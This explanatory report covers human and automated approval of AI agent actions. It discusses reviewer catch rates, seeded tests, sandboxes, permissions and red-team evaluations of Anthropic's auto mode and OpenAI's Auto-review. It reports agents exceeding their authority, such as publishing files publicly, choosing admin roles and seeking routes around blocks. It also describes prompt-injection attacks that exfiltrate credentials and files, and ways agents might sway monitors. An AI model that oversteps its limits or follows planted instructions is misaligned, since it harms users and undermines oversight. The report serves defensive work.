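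A log can prove that reviewers missed harmful requests only when they refused fewer requests than were harmful. If an organization knew that 5 percent of its requests were harmful and its reviewers refused only 3 percent of all requests, they caught at most 60 percent of the harmful ones. But harmful requests are usually much rarer than that. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic's automated monitor blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made in August 2026. This is only a rough guide to how common harm is, because some of those blocks were probably mistaken and the monitor will have missed some harmful decisions. If approval requests were harmful at the same rate, a reviewer who answered 100 a day would meet a harmful one about every 470 working days. Requests that reach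 a person are probably riskier than the average decision, but waiting for real attacks would still be a very slow way to test a reviewer.

Response times add a little evidence about scrutiny. If a command takes ten seconds to read and a reviewer approves it in one, she didn't read it. A long delay is weaker evidence that she did, because she may have been on the phone.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

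To measure the catch rate itself, Anthropic ran a seeded test, reported in the August article. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the test. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

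The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic also gave the same commands to Claude Code's automated reviewer, which judges each action against what the user asked for, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic published how often only one of the two caught a command, and the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
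|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A system that stopped a command whenever either the tester or the automated reviewer objected would have caught 943, or 89.6 percent, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the automated reviewer caught alone. If testers had been as good at catching the 116 commands the automated reviewer missed as they were at catching the rest, they would have caught about 17 of them, but they caught 6. The commands the automated reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people too. An organization that keeps a person as a second line of defense should therefore test that person on the cases the first line misses.

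Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate didn't change with session length. By the end, testers were refusing clearly dangerous commands only slightly more often than ordinary Claude Code users refuse all commands (3 percent). The two groups are different people doing different work, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the testers had stopped reading.

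### How well the result holds up

With 1,053 people each tested once, the 95 percent confidence interval for the main figure runs from about 12 to 16 percent, so chance is not a serious worry. It is harder to know whether developers at work would behave as the testers did.

The testers were probably less careful because the code wasn't theirs. They could also reasonably assume that the environment was disposable, so a destructive command threatened nothing they needed. But they should have been more careful because they knew someone was watching and the command was obviously dangerous, whereas a dangerous command in real work may look routine. The published figures don't show which influence was stronger. Anthropic calls the participants professional testers but doesn't describe their programming experience, so some may have read the command without understanding it.

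Yan's participants had a much higher catch rate, roughly 60 percent, but they often encountered excessive actions, while each of Anthropic's testers encountered only one dangerous command per session. The large gap fits research on rare targets, although the two studies also differed in their tasks and participants.

The decline over a session is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 percent and the 5 percent come from different people. Those who had answered more than 50 prompts may have been slower, more hurried or more willing to give the agent large jobs, and any of these could lower a catch rate without fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, or how many testers saw it late. If 200 did, 5 percent is 10 refusals and the true rate is probably between 3 and 9 percent, but if only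 20 did, it is a single refusal and the true rate could be as high as 24 percent.

Anthropic also did not report a false block rate for either the testers or the automated reviewer in this experiment. A reviewer who refused 14 percent of commands at random would match the testers' catch rate. The testers were probably more selective than that, but the result would be easier to interpret if each of them had also received a harmless command that looked alarming.

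The company also has an interest in the result, since the article announced that Claude Code would use the automated reviewer by default and says that business customers who adopted it complete about 25 percent more code changes. An outside vendor ran the sessions and recorded the answers, which reduces this concern. But the article doesn't say who chose the dangerous commands, and commands that resembled the examples in the automated reviewer's instructions would favor it. Even with a generous allowance for this, the gap between 89 and 14 percent would remain wide.

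Anthropic's comparison of real sessions partly addresses the complaint about artificial conditions. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each. In 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval, the agent did something the user hadn't explicitly asked for that was as harmful as damaging a live database. With the automated reviewer, the figure was 2.4 percent. However, users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have done different work. Many people in the manual group had presumably also written standing permissions, in which case some of the harmful commands ran without anyone seeing a request. The comparison is a fair test of manual approval as people actually configure it, but it doesn't isolate how reviewers respond to dangerous requests they see.

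### Placing the tests

An organization can run a similar test on its own reviewers. The earlier advice on testing recommendations still applies, but some details change because permission requests arrive in long runs and take effect as soon as they are approved.

The organizer should choose the position of each test at random before the session begins, for example after 5, 25 or 60 requests, and give the same reviewer different positions on different days. This allows each reviewer to be compared with herself, which wasn't possible in Anthropic's experiment. Some reviewers will stop work before the sixtieth request, and the organizer should count them, because the people who remain may be the ones with the heaviest workload.

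One test a week per reviewer is probably enough. A reviewer who answers 100 requests a day would see one test in every 500 requests, which is far above the likely rate of real attacks but low enough that she won't come to expect tests. Ten such reviewers would complete 130 tests in a quarter.

The test request also has to fit the work in progress, because a command unrelated to the task is easier to spot. Anthropic's accounts of incidents inside the company are useful models. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. In a third, from the March article, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Each request looks like a sensible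 next step unless the reviewer remembers what the user asked for.

### Keeping the tests safe

Anthropic's rule that a test changes only what the reviewer sees is the right starting point, but testing during live work needs more care than testing in a study environment. The software has to intercept the reviewer's answer before it reaches the agent, because a refusal may make the agent change course on the real task. It then has to show the reviewer the genuine request, which still needs a decision. The organizer should use invented accounts, addresses and file names so that a failed interception harms nothing real, and should mark the test in the log so that an auditor doesn't mistake it for an attack.

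Besides clicking "refuse", a good reviewer might shut the agent down, disconnect a server or call the security team. At least one person on that team should know which requests are tests and be able to tell her immediately, so that the test doesn't discourage the behavior the organization wants.

### A matched set of harmless requests

As with altered recommendations, each harmful test request needs a harmless counterpart. In an example from Anthropic's article, sending code to a shared repository is routine if the repository belongs to the team and a leak if it is public. A pair of requests could therefore differ only in the destination. A reviewer who approves the request to the team's repository and refuses the one to the public repository has read the destination.

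The difference between a reviewer's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests is more informative than either rate alone. Suppose Anna refuses 10 of 50 harmful requests and 1 of 50 harmless ones, while Ben refuses 15 of 50 and 14 of 50. Ben catches 30 percent of harmful requests and Anna catches 20 percent, but the gap between his two rates is only 2 percentage points, while hers is 18. Ben barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so encouraging him to be stricter would mostly hold up legitimate work.

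Ordinary requests can't replace the matched set, because most of them are too easy to judge. When Anthropic evaluated an earlier version of its automated reviewer for the March article, the reviewer blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. That rate is a good estimate of how often the reviewer interrupts ordinary work, but a poor guide to how often it would refuse a harmless transfer that closely resembles a leak.

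Collecting real incidents has a similar weakness. In the same evaluation, the automated reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic found those 52 in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the set leaves out everything that nobody noticed. Human reviewers tested on such a set would look better than they are, because it favors cases that people catch. Real incidents are still good models for test requests if the organizer adds cases that a reviewer missed and that were discovered some other way.

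### How many tests are enough

Small tests are as imprecise for approvals as they are for recommendations. If reviewers catch 3 of 20 harmful requests, the exact binomial 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 3 to 38 percent. Even catching 0 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate of up to 17 percent.

Comparisons need even more tests. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the one Anthropic reported, from 17 to 5 percent, an organization would need about 106 tests early in sessions and 106 late in them. For the same chance of detecting an improvement from 15 to 30 percent after a change in the request form, it would need about 120 tests before the change and 120 after. With ten reviewers and one test a week each, the first study would take about five months and the second about five and a half.

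A small organization may never run enough tests to estimate a catch rate reliably. It can still learn from a few tests by going through the missed cases with the reviewers and asking what they looked at. But it shouldn't report the result as a catch rate or use it to rank individual people.

### Advice with no plainly wrong answer

A seeded test needs a request that the reviewer clearly ought to refuse. Much AI advice can't be tested this way, because two shortlists or two ways of analyzing the same data can both be reasonable. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured scrutiny of such advice by varying it at random.

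In one study, 50 specialists in causal inference, the estimation of cause and effect from data, used an AI coding agent to analyze a dataset and recommend whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. The work involved four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The participants didn't know about the coin flip. If the agent had no influence, they would have agreed with it about half the time, but they agreed 86 percent of the time.

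An organization can use the same method with this measure:

influence = share choosing option A when the assistant favors A − share choosing A when it favors B

The result is 0 if people ignore the assistant and 100 percentage points if they always follow it, and in this experiment it was 72 points. A recruiting department could take the same measurement with two invented applicants of equal merit, recommending one of them at random.

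A high score doesn't prove carelessness, because both options were defensible and some participants may have been persuaded by a good argument. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell persuasion from simply going along. But the agent's preference also made people 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. Having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's would therefore show the organization how often they switch, but it may not stop them from switching.

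The effect was harder to see in the final recommendation. The agent's preference for rolling out or discontinuing the policy, which was assigned by coin flip, shifted the answers by 17 points, which could be chance in a group this small. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the result holds, a manager who examines only the final recommendation would miss the agent's influence, which came through the earlier decisions.

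Asking the participants would not have revealed much either. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. An organization that requires a written reason for each approval may therefore collect slightly reworded versions of the assistant's own explanations.

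## Deciding which requests a person should see

Every approval request uses some of a reviewer's limited attention. If an agent sends her 100 requests an hour and each takes 33 seconds to read and answer, she spends 55 minutes of every hour on approvals. If a sandbox makes 84 percent of the requests unnecessary, the remaining 16 take her about 9 minutes.

minutes of review per hour = requests per hour × seconds per request ÷ 60

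She could use the saved time for longer checks. If she still spent 55 minutes on approvals, she would have nearly three and a half minutes for each of the 16 requests. But she would lose the saving if she ran six such agents at once, which would bring her back to 96 requests and 53 minutes. The remaining requests may also be harder to judge than the ones the sandbox removed. At two minutes each, one agent's 16 requests would take 32 minutes.

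Cutting harmless requests also makes harmful ones a larger share of what the reviewer sees. If 1 request in 100 is harmful and the sandbox removes 84 harmless ones, the share rises to 1 in 16, which should make the harmful one easier to notice. But reducing the number of requests can't make a reviewer perform better than she does when fresh, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The best ways to cut volume therefore also stop some harmful actions without relying on the reviewer.

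### Sandboxes

The 84 percent reduction in permission prompts comes from Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced a sandbox for Claude Code and reported the figure from internal use. Wang and colleagues cite it, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* repeats it, apparently from the same measurement. Anthropic didn't publish how many employees it counted, for how long or on what work. An organization can measure its own reduction by counting prompts with the sandbox on and off.

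The sandbox lets Claude Code change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces these limits, including on any program the agent starts. The agent can work within the limits without asking, and the user gets a request when it tries to go beyond them. Anthropic says both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a manipulated agent could send out private files, and without the file limit, it could break out of the sandbox and regain network access.

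A sandbox also protects against the user's own mistakes. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included sending access credentials to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the attack, because the model's own defenses rely on what the user asks for.

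Sandboxes have drawbacks too. The agent can still damage anything inside the limits without anyone seeing a request, and a company that approves a server is in effect approving everything the agent can do there, which may include sending data out. For example, outsiders reported that planted text could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The sandbox allowed the upload because Cowork needs that service to function. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own credentials.

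Isolation can also hide the agent from the company's security team. Monitoring software on an employee's computer can't detect what happens inside the virtual machine where Cowork runs code, and the logs that Anthropic offers instead arrive after the agent has acted.

Requests shouldn't go to a person who can't judge them. Most Claude Code users are developers who can read a command, but Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork's office users to be able to. It recommends that administrators set fixed limits for these users, with no option to approve an exception.

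### Standing permissions

A standing permission, usually granted with an "always allow" button, lets an agent repeat the same kind of action without asking again. Wang and colleagues found that this was the most common way for products to reduce prompts, and they consider it the worst for long-term security. Each click widens what the agent may do, and they counted only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, that supported narrowing those permissions again.

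Permissions can also be hard to take back. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork in mid-2026, they couldn't find a way within the app to revoke a session's access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but reopening an old session restored it.

Suppose a reviewer approves a $200 invoice and clicks "always allow" for that supplier. If the permission has no limit on the amount, it also covers an invoice for $20,000. If the permission is tied to the supplier's name rather than the bank account, it also covers a payment to a new account given in planted text. A safer permission would cover payments of up to $500 to that account and expire at the end of the quarter.

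AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends tying each permission to a specific command, resource or pattern of details. It also says organizations should be able to audit and revoke permissions, and that high-risk actions should either be excluded or need fresh approval at set intervals. Permission for a whole type of action, with no limit on the details, removes all human oversight of that type.

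### Sorting by harm and reversibility

An organization can also decide in advance which actions are worth a person's time. AWS suggests letting an agent read without asking, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Stricter approval might involve several reviewers or a confirmation through a separate channel. Considering whether someone can undo the action gives a scheme like this for an office assistant:

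| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | Carry it out and log it, such as renaming a file | Hold it briefly so that someone can cancel, such as sending a routine email |
| **Serious harm** | Ask one reviewer, such as before changing who can open a folder | Ask someone with authority, and a second person in the largest cases, such as before a big payment |

An organization can move some actions into the left column by keeping backups. It also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. AWS recommends passing them to a second reviewer or, failing that, usually blocking the action.

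The software that sorts the requests should not be an AI model that reads the same outside material as the agent, because planted text could cause it to rate a dangerous action as low-risk. AWS recommends fixed rules based on the type of action, the resource it affects and signals such as unusual frequency or time of day. An AI model may also assess the requests, but its assessment should not override the fixed rules.

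Sorting has two main weaknesses. Steps that each look low-risk can add up to a harmful result, and people may disagree about which actions are risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to classify. Three AI-simulated reviewers, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, sorted them into safe, needing approval and blocked. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Simulated reviewers can't show how much real ones would disagree, but the result is a good reason to write down the sorting rules.

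### How many requests to send

After sorting actions by risk, an organization still has to decide how risky an action must be before a person sees it. Turan modeled this choice. Fixed rules, or an AI model in unclear cases, give each of the 125 actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically and the rest go to a reviewer, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more requests.

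The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action among her first C requests. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20 percent:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests so far − C))

If C is 25, she catches everything up to the 25th request, 60 percent at the 45th and 20 percent from the 65th onward.

In this model, a dangerous action can get through because its score was too low for review or because the tired reviewer approved it. Sending her more requests reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second. This helps at first, but beyond a certain point it lets more dangerous actions through.

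| Requests before reliability falls (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a simulation, not from measurements of people. Turan chose the reliability formula without fitting it to anyone's behavior and says that the harm from asking too often follows directly from it. In the simulation, 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, but nearly all real requests are harmless. An organization therefore shouldn't adopt 64 percent as a target. The simulated reviewer also does not recover with rest.

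The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is especially optimistic. Anthropic's testers did get worse, as the model predicts, but even at the start they caught far less than everything. An organization could look for its own limit by randomly assigning reviewers light and heavy days and comparing their catch rates in seeded tests.

An attacker might also tire a reviewer deliberately. When Turan simulated one malicious action among 50 routine ones, a reviewer who saw 88 percent of the routine actions approved the malicious one 40 percent of the time, while a reviewer who saw 26 percent caught it every time. If the number of requests suddenly rises far above normal, the system should pause the agent and alert someone instead of passing them all on.

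### Approving a plan

A reviewer can approve a whole plan instead of each step. Wang and colleagues give the example of Devin, a coding agent that asks for approval of its plan before it starts and its code when it finishes. If a task would otherwise produce 30 prompts at 33 seconds each, the reviewer avoids more than 16 minutes of interruptions and can spend part of that time considering whether the steps make sense together. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single prompts, which suggests that people engage more with plans.

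However, a plan contains less detail than the individual requests. For example, "Update the supplier's record" doesn't show the new bank account number. Text the agent reads after approval can also change what it does.

Approving a plan protects the organization only if software holds the agent to it. Systems such as CaMeL do this strictly, but their agents fail more tasks because they can't adapt. A looser arrangement is for the reviewer to approve a list of tools, folders and recipients along with the plan, and to get a new request only when the agent tries to use something that isn't on the list.

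Wang and colleagues also suggest that the agent ask about unclear permissions while the user is still describing the task, such as whether it may contact suppliers directly. The user is already thinking about the task then, and her answer could prevent several interruptions later.

### At most two of three powers

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* cuts the need for approval by limiting what an agent can do in the first place. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these powers in one session:

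- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a recruiting assistant reads résumés from strangers, opens confidential personnel files and sends email, a sentence planted in a résumé could make it email those files to an outsider. If the company removes the email tool, the assistant can still draft invitations, but the recruiter has to send them. If the assistant needs all three abilities, asking the recruiter to approve each outgoing message is a sensible safeguard, and the recruiter doesn't have to approve every file the assistant opens.

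The rule counts powers within a session, but text planted in a résumé could enter the assistant's memory in one session and influence an email in the next. A company that splits the work between sessions also has to control what passes from one to the other.

An agent with only two of the powers can still do harm. For example, one that reads suppliers' websites and updates a public price list could be tricked into publishing false prices, even without access to private data. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection. Like CaMeL, the rule doesn't protect an agent's advice from manipulation. A recruiting assistant that can only write a ranking follows the rule, but the recruiter provides the third power when she acts on that ranking.

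### What products offer

Wang and colleagues surveyed 59 research papers, 21 products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026 and sorted the ways people take part in an agent's security into five categories.

| Mechanism | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on files, networks or tools | 4 | 16 |
| Approval while the agent works | 5 | 15 |
| Written rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Labels that mark which data to trust | 8 | 0 |
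| Automatic checks against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues argue that companies settled on human participation because experience showed it was more reliable than automation. The counts can't establish that. A company may also offer approval prompts because they are easy to build or because they make the user responsible for the result. Wang and colleagues themselves call the current form of human participation "broken".

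The figure for written rules is also less impressive than it looks. The paper's list has 14 entries, but three are for Claude Code and two are for Cursor, so it covers only 11 products. Some of these rules are plain-language instructions that the agent's model is meant to follow, so planted text may cause it to break them. Software that blocks forbidden actions gives much stronger protection.

The survey covers agents' actions, so its categories leave out advice such as rankings and summaries. They also leave out purely automatic defenses such as filters. The researchers relied largely on public documentation and counted which features products offered, without measuring how well those features worked.

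The zero for automatic checks is out of date. It was doubtful even in April, because Anthropic had described Claude Code's automated reviewer, which makes such checks, in March. When Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June, OpenAI's Codex also offered automated review as an option.

They also found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved actions itself when the user had chosen "Needs approval". For example, it created an email draft without asking, and the user could prevent this only by blocking the tool. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, the user had to approve every action that a permission covered and couldn't approve any in advance. Anyone who relies on a product's approval setting should test which actions produce an approval request.

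### Whether approval should be mandatory

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues for fewer approvals and firmer limits. He told Lyons (2026), in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do it well at first, then acceptably, and soon poorly. He compares them to hospital staff who respond to every alarm on their first day and gradually stop after many false ones. He would reserve human approval for cases that absolutely need it.

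According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Amazon instead prohibits destructive actions outright, caps each agent's access and adjusts permissions to the task. Each agent has its own identity in the activity logs, and the person who deployed it remains responsible for what it does. Brandwine admits that limits can also cause trouble, because an agent that can't delete a database may look for another way to get the same result. He says that explaining the reason for the limit to the agent helps a great deal.

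Amazon has a commercial interest in this view. Mint's *AI agents will transform work, but safety must be engineered in* reports that in December 2026 another Amazon vice president, Swami Sivasubramanian, warned that requiring approval for every step leads people to approve without checking. He was promoting a new AWS service that keeps agents within set rules. But after a series of outages, Amazon required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The two positions may be consistent, since a senior engineer who reviews a finished change has more information than someone who approves each command.

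The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias.

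Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, so it conflicts less with Brandwine's position than it may seem. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a database, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The case for compulsory oversight is strongest when mistakes harm outsiders. A company saves money by skipping the review of its applicant rankings, but the rejected applicants are harmed by any mistake. Firm limits don't solve this problem, because they restrict actions, not advice. Wang and colleagues make the related argument that some decisions depend on facts only the user knows, which a better model can't supply.

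The argument against relying on such a law is that knowing about automation bias doesn't prevent it. Most of Li and colleagues' participants missed the manipulation even with a warning beside every answer. An employer could train its recruiters and give them a button to override the ranking, and still find that nobody uses the button. Seeded tests would show whether the oversight works.

Article 14 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Organizations should confirm their date in the current text of the Act before planning around the delay.

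## Handing routine approvals to an automated reviewer

Sandboxes, narrow permissions and approved plans still leave requests that someone has to answer. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a system that sends most of them to an automated reviewer instead of the user. Anthropic's auto mode works in Claude Code, and OpenAI's Auto-review works in its coding agent, Codex.

Both companies were responding to users who had found ways to avoid approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without approval. One configuration file gave Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with no restrictions. Even an imperfect automated reviewer is an improvement for users like these, because nobody was reviewing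 those commands.

### How auto mode decides

Fixed rules let many actions run without any AI check. The agent can read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project folder because developers can undo those edits with version control. Narrow permissions the user has already granted still apply, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most damaging commands skip review.

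Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. A quick check answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Allowed actions run, while flagged ones go to a slow check that reads the same material, reasons in writing and makes the final decision. The reviewer's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting stored data in bulk, sending internal data to outsiders, switching off logging or changing a live system.

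After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask the user. False blocks are tolerable under this arrangement because the agent can usually find another method without interrupting anyone. If 0.4 percent of harmless actions are blocked by mistake, about a third of sessions with 100 actions will contain at least one false block.

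Auto mode also scans web pages, files and other material for planted text before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

### What auto mode's reviewer doesn't read

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations and everything the agent read while working.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action. It also removes the material the agent read because planted text usually enters through it. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside website. The reviewer never reads the file, but it can still block the action because the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords anywhere.

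Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer other sets of inputs. The reviewer did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request when it also received the explanations and the outside material. When it received only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent asks to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic accepted this in exchange for protection against planted text. It has since given the reviewer some facts that software collects without relying on the agent's account, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

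An agent can also pass part of a job to a helper agent. The helper's reviewer would then treat the main agent's instructions as a user's request, so almost anything in them would seem authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions when the main agent hands over the job, and checks the helper's actions again when the results come back.

### How Auto-review decides

Codex works inside a sandbox and normally asks the user before acting outside it, such as reaching a blocked website or changing a file in another folder. With Auto-review, a separate AI agent answers these requests and gives a reason. The sandbox's limits stay the same.

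Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox and asked to go outside it for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of those requests, or 99 percent, and refused 7. Codex found a safer method for 4 of the refused requests and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. OpenAI puts the overall reduction in interruptions at roughly 200-fold.

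These numbers measure convenience, because an approval rate is an equally weak guide to how much a person or an automated reviewer catches.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, describes a reviewer that reads more than Anthropic's does.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the reviewer | Reading, edits inside the project folder, actions the user has specifically allowed | Anything the sandbox permits |
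| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| When the agent has to stop | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Because Auto-review reads the results of earlier actions, it can check whether an account number came from the user's files or from a stranger's web page. But text planted on that page can also reach the reviewer. According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), developers of these systems still have to work out how much a reviewer should read.

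### The companies' own error rates

Anthropic's March evaluation of auto mode covered 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 overreaching ones from its employees' sessions, plus 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick and slow checks together | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

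The slow check reduced false blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it allowed some dangerous actions that the quick check had stopped. Among the 52 overreaching actions, the number missed rose from three or four to about nine, or 17 percent. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is wide, about 9 to 30 percent. The interval for the leaks Anthropic generated is much narrower, about 4 to 7 percent, but real leaks may look different.

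In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of the requests that the company's staff had approved. People approve nearly everything, so some of the approvals it matched may have been mistakes. On invented cases, Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of overreaching actions. It also refused 99.3 percent of actions that resulted from prompt injection, but that figure covers only three types of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading files. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, the rate fell to 90.2 percent. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious and that researchers often agreed with Auto-review's decision. They don't give the number of invented cases, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals.

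### Outside tests that Anthropic arranged

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

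The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, seen and unseen, the unsafe approval rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. If the rate for the unseen attacks also started at 12 percent, it would have fallen to about 8 percent, so the improvement doesn't seem to come only from fixing known examples. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that 7 percent is not an estimate for ordinary use.

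Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode and Auto-review under prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
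| The same Claude models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

The test gives little evidence of how much protection auto mode added, because only about 2 of 2,160 attacks on the Claude models succeeded even with permission checks off. Auto-review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42 of 720. The difference between the two products' results therefore mostly reflects the underlying models.

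None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could be as high as 0.5 percent even if all the attempts were independent. The 10 runs of each scenario tend to have similar results, and counting each scenario only once raises the upper limit to about 5 percent. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they weren't adapted to auto mode. It also replaced both companies' browser tools with its own, so the test excluded any protections built into the originals.

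The comparison is out of date because it used the versions available on 17 July 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results in August. Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the results.

### Independent tests on harder cases

Researchers independent of Anthropic have reported much worse results, partly because they chose harder tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits on what the agent could change were not. It evaluated 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the actions that exceeded those limits (95 percent interval, 73.8 to 87.4 percent).

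Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions never went to the reviewer, because they were edits inside the project folder. Agents often made such edits when the usual command for a job wasn't available. In cleanup tasks, where this was most common, auto mode missed 92.9 percent of the overreaching actions. Keeping earlier versions of the code helps only if someone checks what changed.

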